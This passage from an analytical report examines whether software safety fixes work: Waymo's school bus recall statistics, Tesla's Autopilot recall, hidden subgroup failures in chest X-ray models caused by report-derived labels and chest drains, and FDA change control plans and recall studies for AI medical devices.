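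The baseline is also uncertain. A count of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.43 to 1.47 per million miles, and allowing for this raises the 36 million miles to about 41 million. The 50-day period also begins and ends with a citation, which makes the rate look higher than it was. Counting from mid-September, when most of the fleet got the faulty release, until the end of the rollout gives a rate of about 0.67 per million miles.

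### Why encounters are a better measure

Miles are a poor denominator because most of them involve no school bus. In an 11-week summer holiday, Waymo's fleet would drive 22 million miles and meet hardly any loading buses, so it could complete about 60% of the 36 million miles while barely testing the fix.

NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is the useful figure. If the fleet had 10,000 such encounters in the 50 days, the 12 citations would amount to 1.2 per 1,000 encounters. Engineers would then need about 25,000 encounters without a citation to show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that. During term, collecting those encounters would take as long as driving the 36 million miles, but the count would not grow in July, when schools are closed.

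Citations also miss many violations. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing cars, but many buses elsewhere have none. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are therefore a small fraction of the total. Waymo's first known case drew no citation. If a tenth of the fleet's encounters with school buses involved buses with cameras, and those cameras caught every violation, the true rate would be ten times the measured one.

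An undercount distorts a before-and-after comparison less if the same share goes unrecorded in both periods. That share may have changed here, because Waymo collected data on school buses in Austin, where the cameras are, and its software may have improved more there than in cities whose buses look different.

Austin's counts are probably the best public test of the November fix, because every bus had a camera throughout. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks of classes up to 20 November, then five in about five weeks of classes up to mid-January. The old rate would have produced about seven in the second period, so five is not evidence of a real improvement. If the rate had fallen to a tenth, the chance of five or more violations would have been about 1 in 1,000.

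If nearly all of the first 19 violations came after mid-September, the old rate was about two a week, and the five later ones suggest the rate roughly halved. Waymo was also expanding in Austin, so its cars may have encountered more buses. Given both points, it is plausible that the fix helped, but not that it prevented nine tenths of the violations.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers also requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the cameras led to citations. Waymo's 24 passes in half a school year would be about 0.7% of the total for that period. Its cars therefore did worse than average traffic unless they made up at least 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That seems unlikely for a fleet of hundreds of cars in a city the size of Austin, but only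 Waymo has data on how often its cars met stopped buses.

### What the recall query adds

NHTSA's document opening the query is the strongest official evidence that the problem continued after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as identifying "a large number of reported incidents", of which "a majority" happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency marked the totals as confidential and separately listed only eight citations from the Austin district.

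Those missing totals matter because the public counts don't show that most violations happened after the fix. Austin had recorded 19 of its 24 violations by 20 November, so NHTSA must know of many later incidents, or of incidents that Waymo found itself and reported confidentially.

Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, it could still have made them less frequent. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 9 weeks before the end of the rollout and 30 in the 36 weeks of classes over the following year. Then 60% came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. A car would still have passed a loading school bus almost every week, and NHTSA would have to decide whether the fix was an adequate remedy.

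Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny couldn't check this. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 41 million miles from April to early November, excluding the summer, and it has grown since that weekly figure was estimated. If Waymo's claim is true, that is enough mileage without a citation to suggest, by the test above, that citations fell to about a tenth of their rate in autumn 2025.

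But these months reflect everything Waymo changed after November, perhaps including its instructions to remote workers, so they don't show that the recall remedy was adequate. The later changes seem to have produced much of the improvement. If they fixed the same safety defect, NHTSA could ask why Waymo didn't report them as part of a recall.

The query also covers only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*. That generation runs on about two thirds of the 4,488 cars in the recalls Waymo filed later in November.

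Koopman sees a wider pattern at Waymo. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the construction zone recall of June 2026, Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have started a rapid investigation or taken its cars off the road after the first event instead of waiting for more. Koopman counts 13 events before Waymo decided on that recall. Stopping a whole fleet after every odd manoeuvre would be excessive, and some first events are hard to interpret. For school buses, though, the district had offered Waymo an alternative to both a quick fix and a full stop by proposing a pause limited to certain hours.

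### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Whether software fixes work is also a question for driver assistance, where a fix has to change what the human driver does. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US, in its largest Autopilot recall. The stated defect was that the controls on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, might not be enough to prevent misuse. An over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

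NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for example because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 |
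| The Tesla left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched Autosteer off | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In 59 crashes, NHTSA judged that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. The remedy was aimed at the drivers who didn't react, and it wasn't described as improving Autopilot's ability to detect what they hit.

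At the same time, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the update was adequate. It told Tesla in May 2024 that it knew of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. This number alone doesn't show that the update failed, because about two million cars were eligible for it and even a very good update would leave some crashes. To compare crash rates before and after, NHTSA would need the miles driven with Autosteer on and would have to sort the new crashes by the same rules as the 467.

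NHTSA's tests were more informative. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. This kind of test directly checks whether the update changed what it was supposed to change, so it doesn't need crash statistics. The software tested is also a perception system, since it classifies the driver as attentive or inattentive from the force on the steering wheel and, in cars that have one, the cabin camera. Somebody therefore had to decide how long a driver may look away and what the car should assume when the camera can't see a face.

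NHTSA was also concerned that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Its other concern was that Tesla had sent out updates that seemed to address the same problems without including them in the recall, much as Waymo later made further changes for school buses.

By late 2025, a year and a half after opening the query, NHTSA had not announced a result. Tesla had updated its software many times by then, so a finding about the December 2023 version would apply to software that few of the cars still ran.

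## Unrecorded labelling choices in medical imaging

Outsiders can re-examine some of the data that researchers use to train medical software, though they can't relabel the recordings behind Waymo's or Tesla's software. ChestX-ray14, for example, is a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the dataset's makers extracted these labels from the radiologists' written reports and did not verify them image by image.

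Software that does this typically searches a report for the names of conditions, then for words that cancel or weaken them. Here is how a simple version might treat four invented reports about a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air has escaped into the space around the lung:

| Report | What the X-ray shows | Label for pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| "Large left pneumothorax." | A collapsed lung | Positive |
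| "No pneumothorax." | Normal lungs | Negative |
| "Pneumothorax has resolved." | A lung that has re-expanded | Positive, unless the software treats "resolved" as cancelling the finding |
| "No change since yesterday." | The same collapsed lung as yesterday | Negative, because the report doesn't name it |

The label therefore records what the report mentioned, which isn't always what the image shows. Radiologists write for a doctor who already knows the patient, so they can leave out information a model would need. Whoever decides how the software handles words like "resolved" or "possible" is in effect writing an annotation rule, as the makers of driving datasets do for hidden pedestrians.

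Labels omit some findings far more often than others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review found that 92% of the images with fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists tend to leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care. Like the error described earlier for crouching pedestrians, this one is consistent, so adding more images labelled in the same way wouldn't correct it.

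### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, but the 14 labels in ChestX-ray14 don't record it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took an existing model trained on this dataset and had a radiologist review its mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled every case of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain", and the researchers measured the model's performance on each group separately. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

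| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of the model's positive answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model was much better at detecting a collapsed lung in patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated than in untreated patients, for whom the condition can be life-threatening.

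The overall score hid this because untreated patients made up only a fifth of the cases. If the model's scores for both groups are compared with the same images of people without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

AUC(all) = 0.8 · AUC(drain) + 0.2 · AUC(no drain)

A model that guessed at random on every untreated patient would still score 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85, and many readers would think it was a good detector.

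The published figures don't quite fit this formula, which gives 0.91 instead of 0.87, so the researchers may have used different comparison images for some of them. The last column also exaggerates the difference. If the same false alarms are counted for both groups, the smaller group will have a lower share of correct alarms even if the model is equally good at both. With four times as many drained patients as undrained ones, that alone would lower the share from 0.90 to about 0.69. The AUC doesn't depend on group size in this way, and its gap of 0.17 is large.

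The "bicycle" class in nuScenes also covers two very different cases, but extra labels record whether a bicycle has a rider. ChestX-ray14 has no extra label for drains, but that doesn't show that its makers failed to record a decision. They may have considered one and rejected it, or never thought of it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding hidden subgroups:

- Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This showed that a hip fracture detector that found 98.1% of all fractures found only 90.0% of subtle ones. It can't reveal a subgroup that nobody thought to list.
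- A radiologist can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the drains came to light. Rare subgroups are easy to overlook this way.
- A program can group the test images by the model's internal features and compare error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few. On MURA, the same method separated the known subgroups poorly.

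The third method needs the least expert time, but someone still has to look at the groups and recognise what they have in common.

### Later work on shortcuts

The model in the 2019 experiment is old, so its scores are weak evidence about current products. Later studies have also found the drain shortcut, though, and it can be mistaken for a different problem. Earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of this gap to drains, which were more common in one sex than the other. On CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, the gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of patients (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the test set by drain (p > 0.1). This doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but it suggests that adding X-rays of the disadvantaged sex would not have been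 the right fix unless it also changed the mix of drains.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) studies differences in the image signal, such as subtle variations in how a machine took the picture. Unlike a patient's sex, these differences aren't in clinical records. Grouping images by the model's internal features may miss them too, because training encourages a model to discard them.

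Researchers have also started to use better labels for testing. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tested newer models that answer questions about images in words, and found that a good average could hide failures on particular conditions. Because of doubts about report-derived labels, the study repeated its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax pixel by pixel. This removes the text software's errors, but the outlines still depend on one radiologist's judgement.

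### Writing down changes before release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them. Most go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally needs a new submission, which can make it difficult to retrain a model every few months.

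Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has allowed a manufacturer to describe future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, which must be safe and effective without any of the changes. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends a plan in three parts. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version, explains them in more detail. The right-hand column below is an invented plan for a pneumothorax detector:

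| Part | What the manufacturer describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change, and whether it happens automatically and on all devices | Once a year, retrain on X-rays from more hospitals and update every device |
| Modification protocol | How the company will manage data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of 1,000 test cases and raises no more false alarms |
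| Impact assessment | The risks and benefits of each change, alone and combined, including effects on the rest of the device | The model might get worse on images from portable machines, so test those separately |

The manufacturer should also include a table that links each change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it. This table provides the traceability that engineers in the interviews about driving software found very hard to achieve, but only for planned changes.

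A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it, if the manufacturer uses methods other than those in the plan, or if the new version misses a pass mark. The manufacturer must then check whether the change needs a new submission, and it usually does. Changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so a company couldn't use a plan to turn a pneumothorax detector into a cancer detector.

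The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that uses a drug to highlight possible cancers. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster as long as its accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The manufacturer can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new submission, but would need one for a version used with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

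Pass marks set in advance stop a company from choosing a convenient test after it has seen the results. They don't help with a subgroup that nobody wrote into the plan. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 test cases in the invented plan have drains:

| Version | Found with a drain, out of 800 | Found without a drain, out of 200 | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 760 | 140 | 90% |
| New | 790 | 120 | 91% |

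The new version passes, although it finds only 60% of untreated patients (those without drains), down from 70%. A second pass mark for this group would have stopped the release.

A published example of such an update is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the original version with an update that was made under a plan and also takes account of age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required them to show that the update was at most 10 percentage points worse at finding the disease or at ruling it out.

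The update passed. It detected the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, compared with 41.0% for the original, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The update was right about three more patients in each group, too few to show a real improvement. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well.

The reference labels were unusually strong, since 94.7% of the patients had surgical tissue samples as well as a discussion among specialists. But a margin of 10 points is wide for a detector that finds fewer than half of the patients. Several updates that each lost a few points could also add up to a serious decline if the company compared each one only with the last. The FDA addresses this in its guidance by asking companies to compare each changed version with the unmodified device.

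Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

American carmakers don't need a comparable plan, because they can generally send an update without NHTSA's approval. Such a plan for Waymo's cars could have required every new prediction method to pass a test beside a stopped school bus. The August 2025 release would then probably have failed before it reached the road, but as with the drains, someone would have had to think of that test.

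The medical system would work much less well for urgent repairs, since manufacturers can't list changes in advance for faults they don't yet know about. For devices that went through 510(k) in 2024, the median time from submission to clearance was 151 days. If Waymo had needed a review of that length when it decided on its school bus fix on 30 October 2025, the cars would have received the fix at the end of March 2026. A similar system for vehicles would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and regulators would have to stop companies from using the exception for ordinary updates.

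### What medical recalls reveal

Several recent studies match the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) look for links between recalls and missing clinical tests. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the causes of recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also examines what manufacturers disclose.

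| Study | Devices | Devices recalled | Recall events | Most common cause or problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 events) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given | Problems with use (12 recalled devices) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 | Software (85 events) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 | Software design (68 events) |

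The samples overlap heavily, so the four similar results do not independently confirm each other. The causes differ mainly because the researchers classified them differently.

None of these schemes has a category for wrong training labels. Chen and colleagues list several causes that contain the word "labeling", but these refer to the printed information that comes with a device. A pneumothorax detector that had learned to detect drains would probably count as a fault in "software design". In another 37 of the 162 events, the company was still investigating. As with Waymo's reports to NHTSA, a labelling mistake could lead to a recall without appearing in the public record.

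Many of the recalls had nothing to do with a trained model. Lin and colleagues' examples include a cracked handle, a weak battery and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One device accounts for 27 of their 113 events. A recall rate of 5 or 6% therefore does not measure how often medical AI misreads images.

It is unclear whether better testing before release would prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, and that 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about a study raised the recall rate by a factor of 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which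 includes no effect.

Recall records also leave out some software changes. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the evidence on medical AI, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Lee and colleagues counted only updates labelled as recalls, so they would have missed a repair made without one, like Tesla's emergency light update.

Outsiders who want to look for hidden subgroups seldom have the information to do so. Lin and colleagues found no sample size in the FDA's public summaries for 368 of the 691 devices (53.3%). Their abstract calls this the training sample size, but the main text doesn't, and the median of 300 participants suggests that most of the reported figures are for test samples. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) gave the participants' demographics. Among the devices authorised in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found race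 or ethnicity in 15.5% of the summaries and sex in 43.5%. In Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* found that most of the certified radiology products it examined had no public information about how their makers collected the training data.

All of this is undisclosed but not necessarily unrecorded, since manufacturers may have given the FDA or European assessors much more than the public can see. Even the summaries that report a sample size or demographics don't necessarily show whether the labels came from written reports, radiologists' readings of the images or tissue samples.

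### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

The recall rates for medical devices and vehicles aren't comparable. The medical studies measure the share of several hundred different products that had a recall. Waymo has one main product, and each recall can cover most or all of its fleet.

The rate of harm is also harder to measure for medical AI than for self-driving cars. Researchers can compare Waymo's crashes with the miles its cars have driven. For medical AI, *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports of problems with machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm, but nobody knows how many times the devices were used. The paper concludes that there is no reliable estimate of how often medical AI harms patients.

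The biggest difference from robotaxis is that a clinician often checks the software's answer before it affects the patient. Fibresolve only supports a diagnosis, and doctors can order more tests if they doubt its answer. A radiologist looking at an X-ray can see both the collapsed lung and the drain, whatever the software reports. A robotaxi that fails to detect a pedestrian may have only a second or two to correct the mistake, and usually no human is watching.

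That protection depends on how a hospital uses the software. Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, a radiologist reads 20 an hour, and the software moves suspected collapsed lungs to the front. If it misses an untreated patient, the radiologist might not reach that X-ray for nearly five hours, and could then make the right diagnosis too late.
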